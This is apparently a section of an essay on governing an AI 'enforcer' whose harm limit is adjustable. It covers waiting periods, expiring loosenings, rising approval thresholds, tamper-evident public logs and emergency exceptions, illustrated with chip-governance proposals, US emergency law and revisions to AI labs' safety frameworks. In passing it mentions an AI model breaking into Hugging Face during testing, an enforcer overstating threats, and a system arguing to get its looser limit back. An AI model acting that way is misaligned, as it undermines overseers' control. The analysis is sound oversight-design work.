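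Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is modest because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. An enforcer would likewise keep working at its old setting during a wait. The wait would therefore cause little disruption when the requested step is small, but it would also do little to stop a long series of steps. Ten halvings of q with a 60-day wait before each would take at least 600 days, provided the overseers can't file all ten requests on the same day. A single request for the whole change would take only 60 days. The lock could close this gap by requiring 60 days for each halving in a request.

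The rules must also specify when the wait starts and which changes require one. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a more detailed proposal by a LessWrong contributor, would start the wait when the developer sends an auditor a hash of the model's exact weights. The wait would initially last 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems in more capable models take longer to find. During the wait, the developer could keep training the model but otherwise use it only for safety testing. Blocking training too would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

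The wait would apply to a family of models once any version is substantially more capable than the last model that completed its wait, so a company couldn't avoid the rule through many small improvements. An enforcer's lock needs the same comparison. Suppose a loosening requires a wait only if it raises the multiplier by more than 10%. If the device compares each setting with the one before, ten steps of 9% would more than double the multiplier without a wait. If it compares each setting with the last one that went through a wait, the second step brings the total increase to about 19% and triggers the rule.

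### Rules with an end date

The flexHEG chips described earlier would check who approved each set of rules and give it an end date. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each update state its own lifetime, such as three months, which a clock inside the device would track. If no new update arrived in time, the device would lock down or fall back on a baseline ruleset, which *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) defines as simple and relatively restrictive. The first versions might last only a month so that their makers could fix bugs quickly. Lifetimes could then get longer as the software became more stable, and shorter again if AI began to change very fast.

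Expiry here is meant to make chip owners install the latest rules, which are often stricter than the old ones. Petrie and Aarne describe another way to do this, in which the chip periodically needs a new license that specifies the oldest acceptable version of the rules. Licenses can be delivered through any channel, so this works even for chips with no internet connection. A chip that needs a license every three months can run without a new rule for up to that long, but very frequent renewals burden whoever runs the chips.

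The device can measure time with a secure clock or by counting its own processing cycles. A counter has the weakness that an owner can leave the chip idle and save up permitted use for later. An enforcer could run a clock alongside a count of its decisions, and end the loosening when either runs out. The count would put a ceiling on total risk. In the earlier table, q = 0.01 allowed a catastrophe in at most 1 decision in 10,000, so a loosening that ends after 1,000 decisions carries at most a 10% chance of catastrophe. The same number of decisions at q = 0.1 carries at most 1%. (Both figures leave out catastrophes that arise only from a combination of decisions.)

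The approvers may not agree on what should follow before the current rules expire. In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, changing the rules takes every approver's signature, but some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the current rules. This keeps a single state from using the threat of a lockdown as leverage. In the worst case they describe, a state that has secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips could refuse to sign and so disable everyone else's.

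Making extensions easy leads to the opposite problem. If any single approver can extend the old rules, all the approvers could agree on a stricter update, and one could then quietly extend the old version for some of its own data centers. The chips there cannot detect that a newer version exists.

Aarne and Petrie list three remedies, none of them complete:

- More approvers could have to sign an extension, but this brings back the threat of refusal. With three blocs and a rule that more than half must sign, two of them can hold out against the third.
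- Chips could prove remotely which version they are running. An owner could still claim that some chips had been lost in transit and run them in a secret data center.
- Each approver's private key could sit inside a device that numbers everything it signs, so that nobody could sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of this to future research.

Key holders who refuse to extend a loosening are less of a threat to an enforcer, because the enforcer keeps working at the baseline when the loosening lapses. A secret extension is more of a threat, because a few key holders could keep the looser limit running after everyone else believed it had ended. FlexHEG makes rules easier to extend than to change because a lapse could shut down an entire industry, but an enforcer's lock doesn't need to do this. An extension should require at least as many signatures as the original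 loosening, and the enforcer should regularly prove to all the key holders which setting it is using.

Aarne and Petrie say a baseline ruleset would be hard to build into early flexHEG chips. They add that if nobody can revoke the fallback version, nobody can fix a security flaw in it without the users' cooperation. An enforcer's baseline limit should be easier to build, because it is mostly a particular value of q. The enforcer would also run at that limit most of the time, so the overseers would be more likely to find flaws in the baseline than in a version that rarely runs.

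### Rules that can only become more permissive

The permissive-only rules mentioned earlier are the opposite of rules with an end date. Aarne and Petrie call them a ratchet, and under them an enforcer would have to follow the pattern Higgs described. They are also easy to build, because if updates are optional, chip owners will install only the ones that give them more freedom.

There are legitimate reasons to want such rules. They protect chip owners from abusive additions, such as a demand that the chip report on its user. Aarne and Petrie imagine a major accident that convinces everyone that advanced AI is dangerous but leaves it unclear how dangerous it is. Governments might then ban all computing jobs above a moderate size and add exceptions as they learned which kinds were safe.

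An enforcer's designers might similarly start at q = 1 and lower it as tests went well. But they could not reverse a step if later evidence showed it was dangerous, and the owner of a flexHEG chip could decline an update that repaired a security flaw. Permissive-only rules protect the people they restrict, but with an enforcer, the people it might harm most need protection, and the safer default for them is a return to the baseline.

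### Why the default shapes the bargain

A model from the study of elections gives a reason for caution about making the baseline as strict as possible, even though every loosening ends there. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal considered an official, the agenda setter, who makes voters a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If they reject it, a fixed default takes effect. The voters therefore compare the offer with the default rather than with what they would like best, so when the default is bad for them, the setter can get them to accept much more than they want.

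In a simple example, the enforcer's limit is set on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher is looser. The approvers prefer 5 and dislike settings more the further they are from 5 in either direction. The overseers want the limit as loose as possible, and only they can make proposals. If the default is 2, rejecting an offer leaves the approvers 3 points from their ideal, so they will accept anything up to 8. If the default is 4, rejection leaves them only 1 point away, so they will accept nothing above 6. In general, if the approvers' ideal is v and the default d is below it, they will accept anything up to 2v − d.

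To see what this means for risk, suppose that 0 on the scale is q = 1 and each point halves q.

| Baseline (default) | Loosest renewal the approvers accept | Multiplier at the baseline | Multiplier after renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 256 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 64 |
| 5 | 5 | 32 | 32 |

Moving the baseline from 4 to 2 cuts the ceiling on expected harm from the enforcer to a quarter when no loosening is in force, but quadruples it under the loosest acceptable renewal. The stricter baseline may still be better if renewals are rare, but it almost certainly isn't if the overseers expect to be at the looser setting half the time.

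Romer and Rosenthal later studied school budgets in Oregon, where a district whose voters rejected a budget fell back on an amount set by a formula, sometimes too little to keep the schools open. They concluded that the agenda-setter model explained spending better than the assumption that budgets follow the middle voter's wishes. A few key holders have more bargaining power than an electorate, though, because they can tell the overseers what they would sign. The result also weakens if approvers fear a loose limit more than a strict one. If they mind each point above 5 twice as much as each point below it, they accept a limit of up to 6.5 when the default is 2 and up to 5.5 when the default is 4.

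Letting the key holders make their own proposals would help more than adjusting the default. If any key holder can propose a milder renewal, and the key holders vote on it before the overseers' version, they can choose 5 even when the default is 2. The overseers would also have less reason to wait until the last day, when a take-it-or-leave-it offer is most effective.

### Expiry in American law

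In 1973 a US Senate committee found that four declared emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933, and that together they gave the president access to about 470 special powers. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it.

Presidents usually renewed emergencies. By early 2019, just before Donald Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border, they had declared 58 emergencies under the act and 31 were still in force. Jimmy Carter declared the oldest during the Iran hostage crisis in November 1979. By the end of 2025, he and his successors had renewed it 46 times.

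These renewals are easy because the president, who holds the emergency powers, only has to sign a notice, and nobody else has to agree. Congress originally gave itself the right to end an emergency without the president's consent, but in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled this kind of legislative veto unconstitutional. Since then, Congress has needed either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to end an emergency. It voted twice in 2019 to end the border emergency, and Trump vetoed both resolutions.

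The count makes the act look somewhat worse than it is. Of the 58 emergencies, 27 did end, and many of the long-lived ones are the legal basis for economic sanctions, which governments often intend to keep for years. Still, an expiry date did little where the people who wanted the powers could renew them without anyone else's approval.

The Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, had a stronger form of expiry. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were to lapse at the end of 2005 unless Congress passed a new law. In 2006 Congress made fourteen of them permanent and kept end dates for the other two, which covered orders for business records and wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone.

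Congress extended those two provisions nine times, including two short extensions before the 2006 law. Five of the extensions lasted about three months or less and kept the powers in force while negotiations continued. In March 2020 Congress failed to agree on a tenth extension, and the provisions lapsed after more than 18 years, though investigators could still use them in cases that had already begun.

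The end dates did have some effect. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the government was using the business-records provision to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. When the provision was due to expire in 2015, its supporters needed new votes, and Congress renewed it only in a law that ended the bulk collection. The deadline forced Congress to act, but Congress had a reason to change the program because of the leak. Key holders who aren't told what an enforcer did under a looser limit would probably renew that limit out of habit.

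The fourteen permanent provisions show that a renewal vote can also be used to abolish the end date, and a lock should guard against this. In the threshold scheme described earlier, three of five key holders can lower q below the baseline, but changing the approval rules takes four. Removing an expiry date, or setting it a century ahead, should count as changing the rules and so require four. The device could also reject any loosening that lasts longer than, say, 90 days.

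### Larger majorities for each renewal

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a way to keep renewals from becoming routine. The executive could declare an emergency alone for a week or two, and a simple majority of the legislature could then continue it for about two months. The next two months would require 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later renewal 80%. He was building on South Africa's constitution, which lets a simple majority extend a state of emergency the first time but requires 60% afterwards.

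The required majority rises as pressure fades. Just after an attack, when a quick response may be most valuable, a bare majority is enough, but a year later a fairly small minority can end the emergency. Ackerman's scheme also addresses the weakness Romer and Rosenthal identified. Suppose five key holders have ideal settings of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the default is 2. To get three signatures, the overseers need the holder at 5, who accepts up to 8. A fourth signature requires the holder at 4, who accepts up to 6, and a fifth requires the holder at 3, who accepts up to 4. Each renewal therefore has to be stricter than the one before.

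Five holders are too few for a rising threshold in practice, because a rule that all five must sign fails 41% of the time if each is unreachable one time in ten. With nine holders, the threshold could rise from five to six and then to seven. Even at seven, the overseers would fail to reach enough holders only about 5% of the time, and a failure would mean a return to the baseline.

The overseers could evade the scheme by letting a loosening lapse and requesting an identical one the next day, which would again need only five signatures. The device should therefore count all loosenings in, say, the past two years and apply the threshold for the next renewal. A harder problem is that attackers sometimes become permanently stronger, as Posner and Vermeule's argument about ratchets implies. The rising majorities required for renewal would then end a loosening that ought to continue. The overseers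 would need to change the baseline itself, which should require the highest threshold and a long wait. They could not make this change in the weeks after an attack.

No country seems to have adopted Ackerman's full series of majorities, so the case for it rests mainly on reasoning. The series may also backfire, because supporters of a loosening who know that each renewal will be harder to win have more reason to push for a permanent change early, while they still have the votes.

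### What expiry cannot undo

When a loosening expires, q returns to its old value, but the effects of actions taken in the meantime may remain. Expiry doesn't rebuild a laboratory that the enforcer destroyed or shut down a second AI system that the enforcer created. FlexHEG rules have the same limitation. A chip that reverts to its baseline may block the training of another dangerous model, but a developer who trained one while the rules were looser still has the weights.

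A less obvious problem is that a loosened enforcer might gain money, computing power or access to more networks, which would make its ordinary actions more powerful. The quantilizer's guaranteed ceiling on expected harm depends on both q and the expected harm of an action from the base distribution. Suppose the enforcer goes from q = 0.1 to q = 0.01 and back, and the access it gained makes a typical action five times as harmful when it goes wrong. Lowering q raises the ceiling tenfold, and the new access raises it another fivefold, to 50 times its original level. Returning q to 0.1 reverses only the tenfold increase, so the ceiling stays at five times its original level.

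The overseers can reduce this by listing in the approved file, before the loosening starts, every account, machine and permission that the enforcer may acquire. People outside the enforcer's control would take these back on the end date, ideally after practicing.

Knowledge gained while a limit is loose is harder to take back. The overseers could save a copy of the enforcer before the loosening and restore it afterwards, which would remove any skills or habits it picked up while searching harder. But they would also lose what it had learned about the attackers, which may be the most valuable result of the episode. They could have the enforcer write down its findings for the restored copy, but a system that wanted its looser limit back could use those notes to argue for it. Restoring the copy also wouldn't erase what people had learned. Attackers will have seen how the enforcer behaves at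 the looser setting, and the overseers will know how much more it can do.

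## Public logs of every change to the limit

Scheduling the limit to return to its baseline protects nobody if the overseers can secretly extend a loosening. To prevent this, every change to the limit could go into a public log that the overseers can add to but not rewrite. Outsiders could then check the current and past limits, and the overseers would have to answer publicly for each loosening.

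### A record its keeper can't rewrite

The simplest protection for such a log is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before. If the log's operator later alters entry 40, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 41. The operator can update entry 41 to match, but that changes entry 41's hash, so every later entry has to change too. Anyone who saved the newest entry's hash before the alteration can detect it by comparing that hash with the entry's current one.

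Checking a chain is slow, because proving that entry 40 belongs to it takes every later entry. A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised in the 1970s, needs far less. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, is left. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, give an example with seven entries. Let a to f be the hashes of the first six entries and j the hash of the seventh. Then

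g = H(a, b), h = H(c, d), i = H(e, f),

k = H(g, h), l = H(i, j), root = H(k, l).

To prove that the fourth entry is in the log, the operator supplies the hashes c, g and l. The reader hashes the entry to get d, combines d with c to get h, combines h with g to get k, and combines k with l. If the result equals the published root, the entry is in the log, since nobody knows a practical way to make a different entry produce the same root.

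Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries, or about 20 doublings, needs a proof of about 20 hashes. At the usual 32 bytes per hash, that is 640 bytes. An enforcer's limit would never change a million times, but the device could also log its current setting every minute and reach a million entries in just under two years. These readings would reveal a change that nobody had logged, provided the device reports its setting accurately.

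A similar proof shows that nobody has altered earlier entries. Suppose a reader saved the root, k, when the log had four entries. When the log has seven, the operator supplies l, and the reader checks that k and l combine into the new root. If they do, the first four entries are unchanged. For a log of a million entries, this proof takes at most 21 hashes.

These checks don't stop an operator from keeping two internally consistent logs and showing one to the overseers' critics and the other to the enforcer. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but leave the solution to others. The usual remedy is outside witnesses. Each witness records the last root it saw and signs a new one only after receiving proof that it extends the old one. The enforcer's device would accept a root only with enough of these signatures.

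If there are n witnesses and the device requires m signatures, two conflicting roots need 2m signatures in total, so at least 2m − n witnesses must have signed both. With five witnesses, one dishonest witness might be enough if the device requires three signatures, but at least three would have to cheat if it requires four. Witnesses don't judge whether a loosening is wise, and a simple program can do the job, so an attack would put much less pressure on them than on the key holders.

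### No publication, no change

If the overseers have to remember to log each change, the log will lack the entries that matter most. The device should refuse a looser setting unless the file comes with proof that the setting is already in the log. Besides checking the key holders' signatures, the device would compute the root from the inclusion proof, count the witnesses' signatures on that root, and check that the root extends the last one it accepted. It could do this offline, because the overseers can deliver the proofs with the file.

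The 60-day waiting period can also start when the entry appears in the log, so that outsiders have the full 60 days to object and the overseers can't let part of the wait pass before disclosing the change.

The device should require proof of logging only before it loosens the limit. It should tighten the limit first and log the change afterwards. An attacker who took the log offline could block loosening and keep the device at its baseline, which is a reason to accept proof from any of several logs. However, readers would then have to check every log.

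### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Public logs of this kind already protect most web browsing. A browser checks whether a website is genuine using its certificate, a file in which a company called a certification authority confirms that a public key belongs to that site. In 2011 intruders broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. Engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which anyone can look up the certificates authorities have issued.

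The logs let a site's owner discover a false certificate, though they can't prevent one from being issued. Many browsers now reject a certificate without signed timestamps from at least two logs. A timestamp is only a receipt for a submission, so a dishonest log could issue one and never add the entry. An enforcer's limit would change so rarely that its device could wait for the full inclusion proof, which shows that the entry is in the log.

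Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission from Cloudflare, the internet company that runs a domain-name service at that address. Fina said it had issued them for internal tests and somebody had entered the wrong address, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Someone who had one of the certificates and its private key, and who could intercept the traffic, could have impersonated the service to users whose software trusted Fina. Microsoft's software trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Apple, Android and Mozilla did not. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates.

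The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare did not notice them for more than 18 months. Someone raised the matter on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare's staff misjudged two reports sent through its program for reporting security flaws, and acted on 3 September after a third report appeared on a public mailing list. The same day, Zhang (2025) wrote in *Incident Report*, on a Mozilla mailing list, that three of the certificates were still valid. Fina revoked all of them within 20 hours of Cloudflare's response.

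Cloudflare was better placed than almost anyone to notice the certificates, because it runs such logs itself and alerts customers about certificates for their domains. It admits that its alerts didn't cover certificates for numerical addresses, that its filters couldn't handle the number of certificates it legitimately uses, and that it hadn't turned on alerts for all its own domains because they were too noisy. It was also lucky that Fina submitted the certificates to the logs, since most programs that look up domain names don't require logging and would have accepted them anyway.

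An enforcer's log would have far fewer entries, as long as changes to the limit are kept separate from the minute-by-minute readings, but somebody still has to read it. Suppose ten organizations could each notice an improper entry within a week with probability 0.2. If they read independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If each relies on the others and the probability falls to 0.05, that chance rises to about 60%. One reader who has a duty to check and notices 95% of the time would do better than either group. The overseers could name two or three such readers, pay them from a budget the overseers don't control, and test them by logging improper changes to a dummy enforcer without warning.

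### What publicity costs

In a 1994 article on international crises, the political scientist James Fearon gave the standard account of how publicity makes it harder to go back on one's word. He argued that leaders who publicly threaten another country and then back down suffer politically at home, because voters see the retreat. He called this harm audience costs. A government that would suffer badly for retreating has less reason to bluff, so its threats are more believable. By the same reasoning, overseers who had publicly promised to keep a limit would lose face by loosening it, and rival governments could put more trust in the promise.

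Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard reviewed historical crises in a 2011 article and concluded that voters usually punish leaders only slightly for backing down from a threat. They argued that leaders prefer vague threats that leave them room to retreat, and that voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches the leader's earlier statements. Defenders of Fearon reply that history is a poor test, because leaders who would be punished heavily for backing down avoid getting into that position. In a 2007 survey experiment, Michael Tomz found that Americans thought less of a president who made a threat and backed down than of one who stayed out of the dispute. But his respondents were judging an imaginary crisis in which they had nothing at stake.

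Voters are a serious problem for an enforcer's lock, because a public that wants a looser limit after an attack probably won't mind that the overseers promised not to loosen it. Vague promises are easier to prevent, because the device needs an exact value of q, which the log would show.

### How AI developers revised their published rules

Several AI developers have published frameworks stating what they will do if their models become dangerous. Anyone can see if a framework is later weakened, so these companies offer a rough test of public logs. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, gathered public documents up to 3 June 2026 and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves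 which indicators mattered most, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Anthropic had replaced its commitment to pause with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors were doing. The reviewers also found that companies seldom state their thresholds as numbers, much as Snyder and Borghard would expect of people who want to be able to back down.

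Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns, which is a reason for caution about the grades. The finding about pledges depends less on opinion, since readers can compare the old and new documents. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had already reported that some commitments grew weaker without a clear justification.

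In April 2025, for example, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework. The December 2023 version allowed OpenAI to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to keep developing one only if that risk was "high" or lower. The revision added that OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks in the world have really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

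Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the new version's list of changes omitted the narrowing of a commitment to test fine-tuned models, meaning models given extra training for a particular purpose. An enforcer's log should therefore contain the complete text of each version, so that readers can compare versions themselves instead of relying on the overseers' summary. The Midas Project already tracks changes to developers' policies, and violations of them, on its Watchtower dashboard, which it describes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

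Publicity did not prevent loosening at four leading companies. It may have prevented worse loosening, but outsiders cannot see the revisions that companies dropped for fear of the reaction. The companies faced pressure from competitors, whereas an enforcer's overseers would mainly face pressure from a frightened public. In both cases, the people making the change can say that circumstances forced it, which makes it easier to excuse.

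Not every revision went in the same direction. In August 2026, OpenAI announced another rewrite of its framework after one of its unreleased models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI then made monitoring mandatory when it uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its most capable models. This monitoring requires roughly 20% more computing. The change supports the earlier suggestion that visible but survivable harm can reverse a ratchet.

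### The law on revising a safety framework

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it, and review it at least once a year. The law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

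The developer can therefore put a weaker rule into effect first and explain it up to a month later. It needs nobody's approval, and the justification doesn't have to persuade anyone. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that the law doesn't define a material modification, so developers have some discretion over which changes they must announce. The same duty would be far too weak for an enforcer, since loosening a limit could cause harm well within 30 days.

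The duty to comply has more force. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough for the rule to apply. The duty also gives outside readers a basis for challenging a developer's conduct. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework should have triggered safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, a claim that OpenAI disputed. But a developer that finds a rule inconvenient can avoid a violation by changing the rule before it acts, and it only has to publish a justification.

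Politico reported that the Hugging Face breach fell outside the disclosure rules in California's SB 53 and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily (cited in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend the law so that developers would have to monitor models still in training or evaluation for serious incidents.

Governor Gavin Newsom has since ordered state agencies to speed up work on two newer laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that can assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also presents recommendations from November 2026 that would go much further. The state would set baseline standards itself, require independent testing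 throughout a model's development, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. If California adopts these recommendations, which are not yet law, a developer could no longer weaken its most basic rules by rewriting its own document.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. They see SB 53's main purpose as producing evidence for later policy, and by that standard a public record of weakened commitments is useful even if the law didn't prevent any of the weakening. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI is stricter about timing. Companies that sign it agree to record how and why they changed their framework, and to give regulators the updated text within five business days.

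### What attackers learn from the log

AI developers can publish their rules with little danger, but an enforcer's opponents would study its log. Opponents who know q and the base distribution can run their own copy of the quantilizer and look for attacks it seldom stops.

Publishing the log does the most harm when the enforcer stops some methods of attack more reliably than others. Suppose an attacker can choose between two methods, and the enforcer stops the first 90% of the time and the second 60% of the time. An attacker who doesn't know which is which and picks at random succeeds 25% of the time. One who has studied the log picks the second method and succeeds 40% of the time. If the enforcer stopped each method 75% of the time, the attacker would succeed 25% of the time with or without the log.

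The quantilizer's randomness helps a little, because attackers who know the whole distribution still can't predict which action the enforcer will draw from it. Publication may also deter attackers if the enforcer is strong. However, a log entry made just after an attack, with the evidence for loosening the limit attached, could amount to instructions for repeating the attack.

The parts of an entry are not equally sensitive. The value of q says little to someone who doesn't have the base distribution. The public could learn immediately that the limit had changed and roughly how far the ceiling on harm had risen, while named readers with security clearance saw everything. One possible arrangement is:

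| Part of the entry | When the public can read it |
|---|---|
| That the limit has changed, and which key holders approved | Before the change takes effect |
| The multiplier 1/q, in broad bands such as 10 to 100 | Before the change takes effect |
| The exact value of q and the end date | When the loosening ends |
| The base distribution and the evidence about the attack | When the cleared readers agree, or after two years at most |

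SB 53 has a similar division. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original for five years. They also send the state's emergency services office confidential summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The weakness is that the developer chooses what to redact, so for an enforcer, the cleared readers should have to approve each redaction.

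### Publishing the hash first

If disclosure is delayed, the public needs some guarantee that the text released in two years is the text the overseers approved today. The overseers can provide this by logging a hash of the sealed part now. Anyone can then hash the released file and check that the result matches the logged hash. The device would make the same check before installing the file, so the overseers couldn't log one version and run another.

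A hash alone doesn't always hide what is in the file. If the file is a standard form with 1,000 plausible values of q, an attacker can hash all 1,000 versions in less than a second and see which one matches. The overseers can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it. They then release the number with the contents.

The overseers might later refuse to open an embarrassing entry, or say that they had lost the random number. Each key holder should therefore keep a copy of the file, and the device should reject any further loosening while an entry is overdue. If the entries are numbered and the overseers must open every one, they can't seal two justifications for a change and later open only the one that looks better. These measures don't show that the contents are true, since a false account of an attack also has a valid hash.

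When even the news that the limit has changed would help attackers, the overseers could publish a sealed entry of the same length every week, whether or not anything had changed. With a 90-day delay, about 13 entries would be sealed at any time, and outsiders couldn't tell which, if any, contained a loosening. A cryptographic method called a range proof could still show that q in each entry was above the fixed minimum without revealing the value of q.

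This much secrecy removes most of the immediate audience cost. If the overseers again count anything later at half its value, a reputational loss of 3 that came two years later would weigh only 1.5. Some of them might also expect to be out of office by then. In the meantime, any penalty would have to come from the cleared readers, for example a partner government that can object in private and withdraw its cooperation. The release date should also fall within the term of the officials who approved the change, where that is safe.

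Delaying disclosure protects a temporary loosening better than it protects the baseline limit. Once the overseers reveal an old entry, attackers can see which setting the enforcer returned to, and the enforcer is probably still using it. Attackers could also estimate the baseline by watching which attacks fail. The overseers should therefore choose a baseline that is good enough against attackers who know it.

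## Emergencies: the case against rigid locks, and emergency exceptions

A baseline limit that works against most attackers can still fail against an unusually capable one, and overseers who see that attack coming may have only hours to respond. The locks described so far would require them to collect signatures, publish an entry and wait 60 days before loosening the limit. An emergency exception is a faster procedure agreed in advance.

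### What a missed emergency costs

An attacker who knows the enforcer's limit and has found a method it rarely stops can also exploit the waiting period. If a loosening takes 60 days, they can plan an attack that finishes in a week. The overseers might then understand the attack and know which setting would stop it, but be unable to use it. Faster AI makes this worse, because attackers may soon prepare in days what used to take months, while key holders still need time to read and consider a request.

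A single failure of this kind could outweigh everything the lock achieves. In an invented example, overseers without a lock would make one harmful loosening every five years, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills a million people. Preventing these loosenings saves an average of 200 lives a year. But once in 50 years, an attack that the baseline can't stop kills 50,000 people while the overseers wait. That averages 1,000 deaths a year, five times the number of lives the lock saves. The lock would save more lives than are lost in such attacks only if they came less than once in 250 years.

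The calculation assumes that a looser limit would have prevented all of those deaths. If it would have prevented them in only one attack in ten, waiting leads to 100 deaths a year and the lock is worth having. Overseers can also respond without changing q, by closing airports, disconnecting networks, warning likely targets or sending in the police.

Letting the enforcer retry at the same limit has the same ceiling on expected harm per success as loosening the limit. Suppose the plans that would stop the attack make up the top 2% of the base distribution. At q = 0.1 the enforcer picks one of them 20% of the time, and at q = 0.02 it always does. Up to five attempts at q = 0.1 would find a working plan 67% of the time. Each attempt can carry up to ten times the expected harm of an ordinary action. If the enforcer stops once a plan works, it makes 3.4 attempts on average, so the total expected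 harm can reach about 34 times that of an ordinary action. Dividing 34 by the 67% success rate gives about 50 per success, the same as the ceiling for one decision at q = 0.02.

An exception also gives people a reason to fake or provoke emergencies. An attacker who wants the enforcer to do damage could stage a crisis to get its limits loosened. An official who has wanted a lower q for years could describe an ordinary attack as unprecedented. The enforcer itself might overstate a threat in its reports. Because real emergencies are rare, many of the waivers granted by even a good examiner would be for false ones. If there is one real emergency and ten false ones in 50 years, an examiner who accepts 95% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones will grant about one waiver of each kind.

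The approvers would also be deciding during a crisis, when their judgment is worse. In the crisis figures used earlier, each person approves a bad request with probability 0.55. At least four out of five would then approve it 26% of the time, even if they didn't influence each other. An emergency path operates only in a crisis, so this figure is more relevant than the much lower one for ordinary times.

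These replies reduce the drawbacks of a rigid lock but don't eliminate them. Whether an exception is worth having depends on how much loosening it permits and how well the approvers can check the facts in the time they have.

### Barrington's case for absolute constraints

The firmest defense of rigidity, *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023), concerns AI systems rather than their overseers. It argues for training AI systems with absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts no matter how much good they might do. If an AI system plans to kill millions of people, it may have correctly worked out that this would be for the best, but it far more likely has the wrong goals. A ban on mass killing would therefore improve its behavior, even if the ban could in principle block the right choice.

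The same reasoning applies to overseers who want an extreme loosening. If moving to q = 0.0001 would be right in one crisis out of 10,000, and frightened overseers would wrongly want it in one crisis out of 100, only about 1% of their requests would be justified. An absolute ban is sensible there, especially if nobody can tell good requests from bad ones in time. A ban on q = 0.02 is much harder to defend, because that loosening could plausibly be right in one crisis out of ten.

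Even an absolute constraint needs some tolerance for risk, because almost any action has a small chance of killing someone. Barrington proposes calculating the expected size of the violation and rounding it to the nearest multiple of some number n. If the result is zero, the agent weighs harms and benefits as usual. With n set at 0.01 deaths, a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing one person rounds to zero, but the same chance of killing a thousand people doesn't. Barrington leaves the choice of n to the context. Overseers could therefore loosen an enforcer's absolute constraints after an attack by raising n, so the lock would have to cover n too.

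If an agent rounds each small risk to zero, it could also take a series of them without counting any. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once an agent has taken some risk. An emergency exception could work similarly, with each waiver reducing how much risk the next one may add.

Barrington accepts a stranger consequence. In the example, Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is pointing a 100-chamber revolver at Amber, with one chamber loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, pulling the trigger kills Amber but saves many other people. Otherwise, it only frightens her. Under the constraint Barrington imagines, a 1% risk of killing one person is small enough to ignore, so Ronnie should pull the trigger. Yet if he knew which chamber was next, he shouldn't pull it in either case, because the constraint forbids killing Amber and frightening her would save no one.

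Overseers under such a rule might prefer not to investigate, because a clear answer could end a permission they have only while the facts are uncertain. An emergency exception should therefore list the checks that somebody must complete before it takes effect.

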